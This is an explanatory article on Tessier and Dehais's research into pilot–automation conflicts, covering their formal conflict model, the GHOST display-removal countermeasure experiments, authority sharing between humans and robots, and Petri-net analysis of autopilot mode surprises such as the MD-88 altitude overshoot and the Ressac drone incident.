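# Catherine Tessier and Frédéric Dehais on conflicts between pilots and automation

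## What counts as a conflict in the cockpit

Catherine Tessier and Frédéric Dehais are French researchers who study situations in which a pilot is at odds with the aircraft's automation or with the facts of the flight. They call such a situation a conflict, and much of their work goes into defining the term precisely enough for software to detect one in flight. Their collaboration grew out of Dehais's doctoral thesis at Onera, the French aerospace laboratory, which Tessier directed and Laurent Chaudron, also of Onera, co-supervised. In the thesis, *Modélisation des conflits dans l'activité de pilotage* (2004), Dehais asked whether conflict is a useful concept for air safety.

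Tessier is a senior researcher at Onera in Toulouse and its research integrity and ethics officer, according to the CCNE, France's national ethics committee. Her biography in CNRS News' *Raja Chatila and Catherine Tessier* also lists her as a professor at the aeronautics school ISAE-SUPAERO. Dehais had moved to the same school by the time *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems* (Tessier and Dehais, 2012) extended the work beyond cockpits to partly autonomous vehicles.

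### Why conflict and not error

An assistant that steps in before an accident must have something to detect, and pilot error is the obvious candidate. According to figures Dehais collected, investigators hold the human operator chiefly responsible for 70 to 80 per cent of accidents. He distrusts those figures because investigators already know how the flight ended and nobody counts the accidents that crews prevented.

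His objections to detecting errors are more practical. People usually recognise an error only from its results, so an error detector would tend to alert pilots after the damage was done. Pilots also make errors all the time and recover from most of them, and ergonomists regard making, noticing and correcting errors as part of expertise. A system that flagged every error would mostly interrupt pilots who were coping. An error is also a departure from a norm, and norms vary between groups and even between pilots, who adapt procedures to their own way of working. He treats a conflict as a contradiction, which software can look for while it is happening.

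In *GHOST*, a 2003 conference paper, Dehais, Tessier and Chaudron described conflict as a major cause of air accidents and a precursor to the loss of situation awareness, the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. One of their cases is the July 2002 collision between a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 at Lake Constance. The Tupolev's collision-avoidance system told the crew to climb while the controller ordered them to descend, and no procedure settled which instruction took precedence. Regulators have since given priority to the collision-avoidance system.

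The Crossair crash of January 2000 began with a minor confusion over the direction of a turn. After a night take-off from Zurich, the controller asked the crew to turn left towards a radio beacon. The copilot asked the flight computer for a route to the beacon without specifying a direction, and the computer returned the shortest one, to the right. The captain followed it. The controller repeated that the turn was to the left, and Dehais's reading is that the crew became so absorbed in which way to turn that they stopped watching their instruments. The aircraft kept banking and descending until it hit a field. He argues that the same confusion would probably have had no consequences by day and at cruising altitude.

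Dehais cautions that such accounts of what a crew was thinking are suppositions, which experts piece together from flight recorders. These cases are also all crashes in which somebody found a contradiction, so they don't show how often crews meet a similar one and land safely.

### The definition of 2003 and its two-stage test

Researchers on multi-agent systems, in which several artificial agents interact, had mostly equated conflict with logical inconsistency and tried to avoid it or resolve it by negotiation. Dehais and colleagues thought this approach useless for aviation, because weather changes, equipment fails, crews make mistakes, and pilots are used to carrying on despite some inconsistency. They drew instead on the computer scientist Steve Easterbrook, who called a conflict "a difference that matters", and on Cristiano Castelfranchi, who had described human conflict as the result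 of being unable to achieve a goal that matters. They defined a conflict as a set of propositional attitudes that is not coherent and whose incoherence matters.

In this model, a propositional attitude is a pair (K, T), where K is a set of properties and T is the time interval in which they hold. Philosophers use the term for beliefs, desires, intentions and the like, but the model doesn't use it to describe what the pilot is thinking. It has four kinds of attitude. A goal attitude describes what the flight is meant to achieve. A plan attitude lists the properties the pilot has to satisfy on the way to that goal. An observation attitude records what the aircraft's data show. A crucial attitude, or crucial constraint, lists what must hold for the pilot to reach the goal safely.

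Their worked example is a landing at Francazal, an airfield near Toulouse. The goal is to land there. The plan requires the right beacon frequency, the right course, landing gear down, flaps at setting 2 and good visibility. Only one of these, visibility, is also a crucial constraint. At time 1500 the observation comes in:

| Property | Plan | Observed at time 1500 | Crucial? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
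| Beacon frequency | 116 | 116 | no | consistent |
| Course | correct | correct | no | consistent |
| Landing gear | down | down | no | consistent |
| Flaps | 2 | 3 | no | inconsistency |
| Visibility | good | bad | yes | conflict |

The first stage of the test looks for incoherent attitudes. Two attitudes (K, T) and (K′, T′) are incoherent if their time intervals overlap and no state of the world could satisfy all the properties in K and K′. This stage finds mismatches in both the flap setting and the visibility. The second stage checks whether each mismatch breaks a crucial constraint in force at that moment. Landing with flaps at 3 is possible, though less advisable, so the flap setting remains an inconsistency. Landing without visibility breaks a crucial constraint, so the program classifies the visibility mismatch as a conflict.

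One stage would have been enough to raise an alarm, but the authors kept two because they also wanted to record the inconsistencies that pilots handle without trouble. Dehais adds that a harmless mismatch in one phase of flight can become a conflict in a later one. The thesis also has a third step, which lists what the pilot could give up to restore consistency. In the fog at Francazal, that means giving up the landing and diverting to another airfield.

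What counts as a conflict depends largely on how the software turns numbers into words. A difference of ten metres may count as "equal" at 10,000 metres but not near the ground, so each property needs its own rule of comparison. For altitude, each pilot set the limits within which he or she felt safe, and the software treated only altitudes outside those limits as wrong.

The formal definition in the thesis is looser than the example. It counts an incoherent set as a conflict if any attitude in it shares a property with a crucial constraint. Taken literally, this definition would count a wrong flap setting in perfect weather as a conflict, because the plan it contradicts also includes visibility. The program gets the example right because it compares single properties, not whole plans.

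### Ten pilots and a shortage of fuel

Dehais first tried the model on ten pilots in a simulator at Salon-de-Provence. It was a convenience sample of nine Onera researchers with between 10 and 500 flying hours and one air force transport pilot with 3,500. Each flew a stable, heavy transport aircraft at 3,000 feet through waypoints 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 and then landed. The two tonnes of fuel on board would not last the whole route, so at some point the pilot had to leave it and pass over waypoint 6 or 9, where the simulator added another two tonnes. There were no breakdowns or bad weather. The only crucial constraint was to keep a refuelling point within reach at all times. The software analysed the recordings after each flight, and Dehais compared the results with what the pilot told him in the debriefing.

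The software found a conflict in two of the ten flights, those of the two flying instructors in the group. One of them passed waypoint 4 and headed for waypoint 5, convinced that it was a refuelling point, although the cockpit map showed that it was not. He flew over it, saw that the fuel had not gone up, concluded that he must have missed the spot, and came round to try again. He repeated this, more and more stressed, until the tanks were empty. At time 574, the software found a wrong altitude and no refuelling point within reach, but only the second counted as a conflict.

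The other instructor decided to divert to waypoint 9 when it was less than 50 seconds away. The aircraft's turn was too wide for a direct approach from there, and 258 seconds later it was still circling the point. It too ran out of fuel. The instructor had noticed he was circling but did not change course. The researchers call this persistence in a failing plan perseveration. They had not set out to study it, but it became the subject of their next experiments.

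The other eight pilots completed the mission and reported no conflict, so the software and the pilots agreed on all ten flights. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the experimenters built the mission around one danger and gave the software that danger as its only constraint. The result suggests that a program can turn raw flight data into a sensible description of what a pilot is doing, but it gives no reason to think the program would find a conflict that its makers had not foreseen.

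Another difficulty is that the constraint fails only once no refuelling point is within reach, when a warning can no longer save the mission. Charles Lesire, a doctoral student at Onera, worked on this problem with the same flight plan. In *Suivi de l'activité de pilotage par prédiction et recalage*, he described software that predicts the pilot's next steps three minutes ahead and treats any change of goal as a potential conflict. This can raise false alarms, because a competent pilot on this mission should change goals by leaving the route to refuel at waypoint 6.

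### Who writes the list of crucial constraints

The second stage of the test works only if someone has listed the crucial constraints beforehand. Dehais concedes that his list is incomplete and that the program will therefore mistake some real conflicts for mere inconsistencies. He proposes interviewing pilots afterwards to find out why a missed inconsistency became a conflict, then adding the constraint. This is a sensible way to improve a model, but it relies on the hindsight he had objected to in the study of error. Conflict was also attractive partly because it did not always depend on an outside standard, yet the crucial constraints in the thesis come largely from flight rules, airline policy and official procedures.

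The remaining advantage is still useful. Aviation has unusually thorough written rules, and a few constraints for each phase of flight make a far shorter list than all the mistakes a pilot might make. The detector also doesn't flag slips that affect none of those constraints, which should spare pilots many pointless alarms. It is probably fairest to call it an error detector that filters errors well by their consequences.

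### From one pilot to two agents

In his thesis, Dehais redefined a conflict as a state of the world in which one or more agents cannot reach an important goal. A goal may be important because of a social duty such as arriving on time, because of a rule, because survival depends on it, or because people need to stay consistent with their surroundings. Dehais also added the agent to each propositional attitude, turning the pair (K, T) into a triple (A, K, T), so that the model could distinguish the captain's plan from the controller's. The new definition shifted the emphasis from a mismatch in a description to an agent who is blocked, although the program still detected conflicts by finding mismatches.

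By 2012 the definition was based on actions. In *What the heck is it doing?*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais treat the human operator and the autopilot as two agents acting on one aircraft. The autopilot counts as an agent because it can change mode without the pilot's consent, and sometimes despite what the pilot does. A conflict arises when one action tends to take the system to one state and another tends to take it to a different state, though each action may make sense within its own agent's plan. As before, the incoherence must also matter to the mission or to safety.

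Pizziol and colleagues sort conflicts by their source:

- In a knowledge conflict the agents want the same thing but have different information. Both want to be at 5,000 feet; one estimates the present altitude at 6,000 and the other at 4,000, so one descends while the other climbs.
- In a logical conflict the goals themselves contradict each other. The aircraft is at 4,000 feet, and one agent wants to climb to 6,000 while the other wants to descend to 2,000.
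- In a physical conflict the goals are compatible in principle but draw on the same limited resource. One agent needs thrust to climb and another needs it to turn, and the engines cannot supply enough for both.

The two altitude cases look the same from outside, with one agent trying to climb and the other to descend. Better information could resolve the first but not the second, where the agents have to find a trade-off. The 2012 paper focuses on knowledge conflicts, especially those that follow an automation surprise, in which the automation does something the operator did not expect or does not understand. A typical case is an autopilot that disconnects without the crew noticing.

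The early examples fit this last definition badly. At Francazal, a pilot wants to land in fog, which has no plan and takes no action. In the two-agent scheme, the fog would be an uncontrolled event, like an engine failure. The pilot who circled waypoint 5 held a false belief and had not read the map, but had no opponent either. Even in the Crossair case, the computer calculated the shortest route because nobody had asked for another, so it was hardly overriding an instruction. Of these cases, the 2002 collision comes closest to a real disagreement between a machine and a human, but the human was a controller on the ground.

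A broad definition can be defended because in all these cases somebody is committed to a course that the facts or another agent rule out, and one method of detection might work for all of them. But Dehais concluded that pilots persist more because of a conflict's psychological pull than because of its logic, and there is no reason to assume that fog and an autopilot affect pilots in the same way. An autopilot can act again after the pilot has responded to it, and it can be right. In 2004 Dehais still listed as future work an experiment in which the autopilot causes the conflict, for instance by changing mode unexpectedly.

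## The GHOST experiments and the removal of information

The two flying instructors who ran out of fuel in the first experiment persisted even though the displays in front of them showed all the information they needed. Perseveration describes what a person does. It is easy to confuse with attentional tunnelling, in which a person's attention locks on one display or task and they don't notice other important information.

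Tunnelling can lead to perseveration, because a pilot who misses the evidence against a plan has no reason to drop it. But a pilot can also see the evidence and carry on. In 2003 Dehais and colleagues treated tunnelling and perseveration as one syndrome, an excessive focus on a single display or task. The difference matters for any remedy, because freeing a pilot's attention will not help if the pilot has already noticed the danger and decided to accept it.

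Dehais doubted that mental overload explained the instructors' behaviour, because neither seemed too busy to look down and find the information. He suspected that the fear of running out of fuel had transfixed them. He hypothesised that stress disrupts the brain's control of attention and fixes it on the source of danger, much as some brain injuries leave patients unable to abandon a course of action. He also drew on studies of commitment in social psychology, which suggest that the more people have invested in a goal, the harder they find it to give up.

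### Where the 40 per cent figure comes from

Dehais and colleagues wrote in 2003 that perseveration had been responsible for more than 40 per cent of casualties in civil air crashes. Dehais, Goudou and colleagues repeated the claim in *Towards an anticipatory agent to help pilots* (2005). The claim comes from *Objectif : destination*, a study by the French air accident investigation bureau (BEA) of 60 accidents in France between 1991 and 1996. All 60 were in general aviation, which excludes airlines, and involved pilots flying under visual flight rules. These accidents made up 4.5 per cent of the general aviation total but caused 100 of the 240 deaths, or about 41.5 per cent.

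The figure therefore tells us nothing about airliners. It also measures motive more than behaviour, because BEA chose accidents in which the pilot had badly wanted to arrive, for example to attend a business meeting. At least seven of the 60 pilots had deliberately broken off the flight and had an accident while landing in the countryside, which is close to the opposite of perseveration.

The total number of deaths also looks doubtful. The BEA gives yearly averages of 265 accidents and 48 deaths, and its totals are exactly five times those numbers, although the period covers six years. If the averages are right, the share of deaths falls to about 35 per cent. Dehais described the sample correctly in his thesis, but on his defence slides he again applied the 40 per cent figure to civil aviation.

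For airline crews, Dehais had more relevant evidence from a study of 2,000 approaches in thunderstorms by Rhoda and Pawlak of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He reports that two thirds of the crews continued the landing despite the safety rules. Crews were more likely to do this at night, when following another aircraft, or when running at least 15 minutes late. With so many crews continuing, most of these landings must have ended safely.

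### Taking the display away

Anyone designing a warning for a tunnelled pilot faces a paradox: a warning cannot help someone who no longer notices warnings. Alarms add information to the cockpit, and the pilot has stopped taking information in. Dehais and colleagues proposed to remove some instead. Their cognitive countermeasure is a change to the display meant to free locked attention, and it has three steps:

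- The system briefly removes the instrument the pilot is staring at.
- It puts a short message in the same place.
- It directs the pilot to a central screen, which explains the problem and suggests a way out.

The reasoning comes from the psychologist Michael Posner's work on attention. To look at something new, a person has to disengage from the current object, shift, and re-engage with the next. An alarm may attract attention, but it does little to help a pilot who cannot disengage. Removing the instrument is supposed to disengage the pilot's attention, and the message then appears where the pilot is already looking. Part of the evidence came from patients with brain injuries, so applying it to healthy pilots relies on Dehais's assumption that stress has similar effects.

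Removing an instrument also makes it harder for a pilot who is using it to find a runway in fog to continue the approach. Dehais intended this effect too, and it would occur even if the theory of attention were wrong.

### Fog over Francazal

GHOST, the set-up for testing the idea, ran on two laptops and a projector, which made it easy to take to the pilots. They used a joystick and keyboard to fly a twin-engined Cessna 310 in FlightGear, an open-source flight simulator. The experiments used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a hidden experimenter created the fog, made an engine fail and sent the countermeasures while the pilots assumed the machine was acting by itself. The pilots also believed the flights would help validate software for recognising a pilot's intentions.

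In two of the three scenarios, the pilot flew from Toulouse-Blagnac over three radio beacons to Francazal, where landing was impossible. In one, fog hid the runway until it was too late to land. In the other, the runway was visible from a distance but disappeared as the aircraft approached. The right decision was to return to Blagnac. Dehais designed the scenarios to tempt pilots into trying again, because they had glimpsed the runway and could locate it with a beacon. The beacon did not allow an instrument landing, however. In fog, pilots had to rely on the horizontal situation indicator, a dial showing the route to follow, so the experimenter knew where to send the message.

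Dehais and colleagues reported 21 flights from December 2002, and the thesis covers 22. The two accounts of the landing scenarios differ:

| Result | 2003 paper | 2004 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated pilots who turned back | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |
| Untreated pilots who crashed | 4 | 4 |
| Untreated pilots who landed by luck | 3 | 2 |
| Treated pilots who turned back | 9 of 12 | 10 of 13 |

The extra treated pilot explains the change from nine to ten. The untreated group is harder to reconcile, because five of its seven rows differ between the two tables in the scenario, the number of circuits or the outcome, and no reordering of the pilots makes them match. The thesis text also still mentions three lucky landings, while its table lists two. The later table is probably more reliable, because it agrees with the defence slides and Dehais lists each pilot's age and flying hours alongside it. In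 both tables, most untreated pilots persisted and most treated pilots turned back.

Three treated pilots did not turn back. One noticed no countermeasures, flew five circuits before the experimenter intervened, and crashed. He said afterwards that he had been obsessed with the idea of landing. Dehais and colleagues took this as a sign that perseveration becomes harder to break the longer it lasts, though it is a single case. Another pilot landed at Francazal and said he had knowingly flown badly to test the simulator. The third crashed. In 2003 Dehais and colleagues gave the same explanation for him, but according to the thesis, he saw the countermeasures and offered no real explanation.

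Only two pilots flew the third scenario, in which the left engine failed in fog. Both concentrated on holding their course and did not notice the loss of power. One received a countermeasure and landed at the nearest airfield, while the other received none and crashed.

### What the pilots saw and remembered

The published idea was to remove the dial for a few seconds. According to the thesis, 13 of the 14 treated pilots instead saw it blink three times, disappearing for 0.3 seconds each time, with the message visible while it was gone. The other pilot lost the dial completely for 30 seconds. He thought the instrument had failed, climbed, and looked for a way out of the fog. His decision to give up on Francazal was sensible, but it looks more like an ordinary response to a broken instrument than a sign that removing the dial had freed his attention.

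The wording of the messages mattered. The experimenter first sent "Don't land" or "Landing impossible" to five pilots, and none of them changed course. Some took the message for a fault in the simulator and others did not notice it. A few seconds later the same pilots saw "Return to Blagnac" in the same place and turned back. An order to go around, the standard instruction for breaking off a landing, worked almost at once on the two pilots who received it. One experienced pilot explained that someone who is lost needs solutions, and that "don't land" offers none. Repetition may also have helped the second message, but the episode suggests that putting a message in the pilot's line of sight was not enough.

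The accounts also appear to contradict each other on whether pilots knew that the system had helped them. In the 2003 paper, all the pilots credited the countermeasures with changing their minds. On the slides, they did not remember having been "helped". According to the thesis, the experimenter used countermeasures for two purposes, which explains most of the difference. Pilots who turned back to Blagnac credited the countermeasures. Eight pilots had also received messages about smaller slips, such as leaving the landing gear down after take-off, and all eight corrected the slips but did not remember the help. They responded after two rounds of blinking on average.

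One disagreement remains, since the 2003 paper reports that pilots praised these small reminders in the debriefing. The praise is weak evidence, because the experimenter asked pilots whether the countermeasures had influenced them only after explaining perseveration and the purpose of the countermeasures. Dehais also reported that the interventions had disturbed nobody, yet he quotes a military pilot who said he had felt violated by them, even though they helped.

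### Were the groups comparable?

Neither account describes assigning pilots to the two groups at random. In the 2003 table, five of the seven untreated flights ended after one circuit of Francazal, whereas every treated pilot had flown at least two before the experimenter intervened. In the thesis, three untreated flights ended after one circuit. If the experimenter always waited for the second circuit, a pilot who crashed on the first attempt or turned back unprompted could not enter the treated group.

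It is fairer to compare only pilots who reached a second circuit. In the thesis figures, none of the four untreated pilots turned back, compared with ten of the thirteen treated pilots. The difference remains, but it now depends on only four untreated pilots. Experience doesn't explain the difference, because the untreated group had the higher median flying time, 1,000 hours compared with 115.

A more serious problem is that the treated pilots got not only an interruption but also advice to go back to Blagnac, which the other pilots didn't get. The same words on the central screen, or from an air traffic controller, might have worked equally well.

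Dehais called the trials preliminary and acknowledged that the type of removal, the message, its purpose and its timing had all varied between pilots. He also noted that the pilots did not know the aircraft well, and that some may have kept trying to land because the experimenter had asked them to. For the next experiment he proposed four groups: removal alone, removal with a relevant message, removal with an irrelevant message, and no countermeasure. None of these groups would get the message without the removal, so the experiment could not show that taking information away works better than adding it.

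### Operators against a robot

Dehais ran a better-controlled test with Mickaël Causse and the psychologist Sébastien Tremblay. In *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation* (2011), they asked 23 people to operate a real ground robot from a closed room, using its video feed. The operator had to drive the robot around a metal target and read the words on both sides. Midway through, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event, and the robot began to drive itself back to base. Moving the joystick gave control back to the operator until he or she let go.

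Three visual changes signalled the event. The battery icon turned orange with the words "Low battery", the new driving mode flashed twice, and the mission label changed to "Back to base". All the participants had practised this failure and knew that they should let the robot return to base. For the treated group, the video also disappeared for one second. An explanation then appeared in its place for three seconds and stayed on top of the restored video for three more.

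Eight of the 12 untreated operators kept driving towards the target. All eight were surprised by the robot's behaviour and said they had noticed none of the three changes. All 11 treated operators noticed the failure, and ten let the robot return. The other knew about the battery but thought there was enough charge left, and carried on for 50 seconds until the experiment ended. This operator persevered without tunnelling, and the countermeasure had no effect on that perseveration.

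Dehais and colleagues also recorded heart rate and eye movements after the battery event:

| Measure | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level | 11.48 beats per minute | 1.55 beats per minute |
| Share of time looking at the video | 91.13% | 60.05% |
| Screen areas looked at | 4.66 | 7.81 |
| Change in rate of gaze shifts | −31.59% | +328.33% |

They read these figures as signs of less stress and freer attention. But most of the treated operators had stopped driving by then, while most of the others were still struggling with the robot. A person who has decided to hand over control has less reason to watch the video or feel tense, so that decision could explain the differences.

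The first second is more informative, because the video had disappeared and the explanation had not yet appeared. Nine of the 11 treated operators looked elsewhere in that second, five at the battery gauge, three at the mission label and one at the map. This is the best evidence in these experiments that removal by itself can shift a person's gaze. It does not show that removal alone would have changed anyone's decision, because the explanation followed immediately.

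The robot also stopped during the countermeasure, which gave the operators who received it a pause that the others lacked. The countermeasure came at the same moment as the failure, so it may have prevented a struggle with the robot, but it did not have to end one that had already begun, whereas the GHOST messages did.

*Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions* (Dehais, Causse and colleagues, 2012) describes the same scenario with 13 operators and no countermeasure. Nine of them persisted, and none of those nine looked at the battery indicator after the failure, while the other four all did. These 13 look like the 12 controls from 2011 plus one person. Adding a 23-year-old to the 2011 group would change its average age from 28.25 to the 27.84 reported in 2012. The numbers of screen areas are also consistent with one added person, but the reported spread in years of education is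 not, so it is uncertain whether the groups overlap.

This overlap matters because the 2011 authors reported assigning participants to the two groups at random. In 2012, Dehais and colleagues presented the test without countermeasures as a separate study and said countermeasures were still under investigation, which sounds more like two successive experiments. If the control group was tested first, changes in recruitment or equipment could account for part of the difference. The 2012 authors also warned that their sample was small and that they had tested only one kind of event.

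They also noticed that the four operators who let the robot go had looked around the screen more from the start of the mission and had lower heart rates even before the battery event. Some people may be less prone to tunnelling. The evidence from four people is only suggestive, but this possibility is why random assignment is important in groups of this size.

### Towards the airliner

Airbus funded Dehais's postdoctoral position for the two years after his doctorate. A preparatory study had already concluded that the system could work in Airbus cockpits, because their digital screens can replace flight data with text. A colleague had built an interface that could do this on the primary flight display, which shows altitude, speed and attitude. The plan in 2005 was to put crews in conflict with the autopilot in an Airbus simulator and use an eye-tracker to find out where to show each message.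 Dehais also wanted to try deliberately mistaken countermeasures. This test was important because the device can hide an instrument from a pilot who needs it.

*The perseveration syndrome in the pilot's activity* (2010), which Dehais and Tessier wrote with Christophe and Reuzeau, presents Ghost as an Airbus research programme and describes its two experiments as preliminary. Two years later, Dehais and his co-authors on the robot study cited this work as showing that countermeasures worked with commercial pilots as well as light aircraft pilots. The 2011 authors had more cautiously described the results in aviation as preliminary, and had left it to future experiments to test whether countermeasures help people who have missed audible alarms. Airline cockpits rely heavily on such alarms, but the robot's operators had received only visual ones.

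The 2011 paper also restricted countermeasures to a last resort, for when ordinary alerts had failed and safety was at risk, for example from a collision or a serious fuel error. It acknowledged that removing information could be dangerous even for a moment, and called for a reliable analysis of the situation before any system did so. In the GHOST trials, a human experimenter had made that judgement, deciding when to step in and what to tell the pilot.

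## Who has control, and mode changes the pilot does not see

Software that took over the experimenter's job in GHOST would have to work out who is controlling the vehicle and who may take control from whom. Tessier and Dehais formalised this problem with Stéphane Mercier, Tessier's colleague at Onera. *Authority management in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010) describes a mission in terms of the authority that the human and the machine each have over the things they need.

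### Authority instead of autonomy

Engineers usually ranked machines by level of autonomy, as Sheridan and Verplank did in 1978 with a ten-level scale. Tessier and Dehais object that each level fixes what the human and the machine do, so a handful of levels cannot cover the variety of a real mission. The scales also give no rules for moving between levels. Autonomy also describes only the machine, and designers often treat the operator as a backup who never fails. The concept of authority applies to the human and the machine in the same terms.

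An agent X has authority over a resource R with respect to another agent Y if X can control R to Y's detriment. A resource is anything a plan depends on, such as steering, battery charge, a piece of information or a safe distance from obstacles. Authority has three grades:

- **Access:** X can use R to achieve a goal, but has to wait if Y is using it.
- **Pre-emptability:** X can use R as soon as X needs it, taking it from Y if necessary.
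- **Control guarantee:** once X controls R, Y cannot take it away.

X has a guarantee exactly when Y cannot pre-empt, so X can gain one only if Y loses a right. For a robot's steering, the main combinations are:

| Robot's right | Operator's right | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Pre-emptability | The operator can take the steering and keep it |
| Access | Access | Whoever has the steering keeps it until letting go |
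| Pre-emptability | Pre-emptability | Each can take the steering from the other at any time |
| Pre-emptability | Access | The robot can take the steering and keep it |

In two more extreme cases, one agent has no access at all. The table also shows that when both agents have only access, each has a guarantee without being able to pre-empt, so the guarantee isn't really a third step up.

Suppose the robot is driving itself to a waypoint when the operator moves the joystick. If both can pre-empt, the operator takes the steering, the navigation software takes it back, the operator takes it again, and no rule ends the exchange. Mercier and his co-authors call this state competition and warn that it can be dangerous. If both have only access, they call the state cooperation. This is also risky, because an operator who sees an obstacle would have to wait for the robot to release the steering.

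### Replanning, reassigning authority and dropping a goal

Their authority controller is a program on board the robot. It represents the current plan as a graph in which each arrow means "needs". For example, driving to the waypoint needs a position, energy, the steering and a safe distance. The controller checks this graph for two faults: a resource has disappeared while a task depends on it, like the battery charge in the ground-robot experiment, or two tasks are using a resource that only one can use.

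When the controller finds a fault, it first requests a new plan from the planning software that keeps everyone's goals and rights as they are. If the operator has taken the steering, the robot can wait for the operator to release the joystick and then resume its route. If no such plan exists, the controller changes who has authority over what, which gives the planner more options. If that fails too, the controller accepts a plan that gives up one or more goals.

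In one example of a change in authority, the operator drives the robot too close to an obstacle. The robot gains pre-emptability over the steering before the operator loses it, so the two are briefly in the state of competition. The robot then restores the safe distance and releases the steering. The 2010 paper calls the robot's gain temporary, but in the French journal article *Détection et résolution de conflits d'autorité dans un système homme-robot*, Mercier, Tessier and Dehais leave the new rights in place. The operator can steer again but has not regained the authority to take the steering from the robot.

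They left open what should justify such a change, a question they call meta-authority. Their trials with the ground robot tested only one of the controller's options, sending the operator a message. They left for later experiments whether the robot could adapt its own plan to an unexpected takeover, or take authority when the operator did nothing.

### Petri nets

Rules about authority settle who may take control, but they don't ensure that each agent knows what the other is doing. When an autopilot disconnects without the pilot noticing, for instance, nobody is competing for the controls. Tessier, Dehais and Sergio Pizziol used Petri nets to find such situations.

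A Petri net is a diagram with two kinds of node. Places stand for states, such as "autopilot climbing", and transitions stand for changes of state. Arrows run from places to transitions and from transitions to places. A token in a place marks that state as current. A transition can fire when all the places leading into it hold enough tokens and its event occurs, for example when the pilot presses a button. Firing removes tokens from the places before the transition and adds tokens to the places after it. The net is written ⟨P, T, F, B⟩, where P and T are the sets of places and transitions, and F and B record the arrows in each direction.

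In a simple example, one token represents the autopilot's state and another represents what the pilot has reason to believe that state is. Both start in state S1. A shared transition needs both tokens in S1 and moves both to S2. A second transition moves only the autopilot's token to S2. Once this second transition fires, the shared transition lacks a token it needs. If nothing can return that token to S1, the shared transition is dead, meaning it can never fire.

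In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) distinguish two ways in which the pilot's token can fail to move when the autopilot's does. In a hidden transition, the autopilot changes mode (its current way of operating) without signalling the change to the pilot. In an unseen transition, the autopilot signals the change, but the pilot misses it. The researchers regard the first as a design fault and the second as a potential vulnerability.

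### The aircraft that climbed past 5,000 feet

Their first real case in 2012 was an incident from a NASA study, in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. An MD-88 crew had clearance to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The autopilot had a "pitch mode", which determined how the aircraft climbed, and a separate altitude capture, which was supposed to stop the climb at the chosen height. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, gives the sequence:

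1. The captain set 5,000 feet, which armed the capture, and chose a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute.
2. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to a mode that adjusts the climb to hold a constant airspeed. The capture stayed armed.
3. Three seconds later, the autopilot entered a levelling-off mode by itself and disarmed the capture, because the new mode was now doing its job.
4. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode.
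5. The aircraft passed 5,000 feet still climbing. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm", and intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

The capture had armed, but the captain had unknowingly cancelled it. In Pizziol and colleagues' Petri net, reaching the target altitude can trigger the change to holding that altitude only if there is a token in "capture armed" or "levelling off". The autopilot removed the token from the first place in step 3, and the captain's action removed it from the second in step 4, so reaching 5,000 feet could not trigger the change. The display had changed at step 3, but the captain had no real chance to read it in a tenth of a second.

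### The drone that skipped a phase

The other case arose during an experiment on something else. In July 2011, Onera was flying Ressac, an unmanned helicopter, on a three-phase route to waypoints alpha, beta and gamma, in that order. During the first phase it began to rain, and the safety pilot took manual control with a switch that cut off the automation. The onboard software could not detect the position of that switch.

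While bringing Ressac in to land, the safety pilot happened to fly it over alpha. The software recorded the waypoint as reached and moved on to phase 2. It also sent a message that would normally have updated the procedure on the ground, but the procedure had stopped when the safety pilot took over, so the update was lost. When the rain ended, the team restored automatic flight and expected Ressac to resume phase 1, but it headed for beta. The operators began to panic, and nobody on the team worked out what Ressac was doing, although about a dozen others were monitoring the mission or doing related jobs.

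No component had failed. The software was still counting waypoints without registering that a human was flying, and the humans did not know it was still counting.

### Why the method looks for dead transitions

In the Ressac problem, the software is in phase 2 while the team's procedure is in phase 1. A Petri net represents these as two different places, and nothing in the diagram marks them as contradictory. To detect the mismatch directly, someone would have to list every pair of states that should not occur together, which Pizziol and colleagues consider hardly possible. A program can instead look for dead transitions, which it can find from the structure of the net alone. In the Ressac net, the transition that should have moved the team's procedure to phase 2 was dead because its triggering message would never come again.

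Deadness alone does not prove a conflict, because in a plan that runs only forwards every completed step is also dead, which is harmless. The 2014 method therefore also checks whether the surrounding part of the net matches a known pattern of conflict. In one pattern, the autopilot changes state by itself. In another, it silently undoes the pilot's action, and in a third, the pilot's action changes something else as a side effect.

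John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, had analysed the MD-88 case differently. He wrote down that a pilot might plausibly believe that the pitch mode controls how the aircraft climbs, and that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot disarms it. He then built simplified models of the autopilot and of this belief, and used a program called Murφ to try every possible sequence of events until the models no longer matched. The program found the incident in 0.24 seconds. It also found that a repair proposed by the researchers Leveson and Palmer would surprise the pilot in a new way, because choosing to hold an altitude would now disarm the capture.

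Pizziol and colleagues object that this method depends on assumptions about the pilot's mental model. Rushby accepts that nobody can inspect that model, but argues that this is unnecessary because he aims to find designs that violate reasonable expectations, which can be drawn from training materials.

The Petri net method also makes assumptions about the pilot. The 2014 model assumes that pilots know the autopilot's logic and correctly understand every message they notice. Rushby's pilot has an oversimplified idea of the machine, whereas the pilot in the 2014 model understands the machine but misses some messages. Each method should therefore find problems that the other overlooks, and the 2014 flight test produced both kinds.

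### Ten pilots and three predicted conflicts

For that test, Pizziol and colleagues designed an autopilot based on several real ones and searched its Petri net for dead transitions. They found three and built each into a 15-minute flight in a moving simulator. The ten pilots were French defence staff from the ISAE campus, with between 55 and 12,000 flying hours. They knew they would face abnormal situations. Each took a 20-minute tutorial, had to recall the autopilot's logic correctly at least twice, and then trained for an hour, including recovery from the three critical situations.

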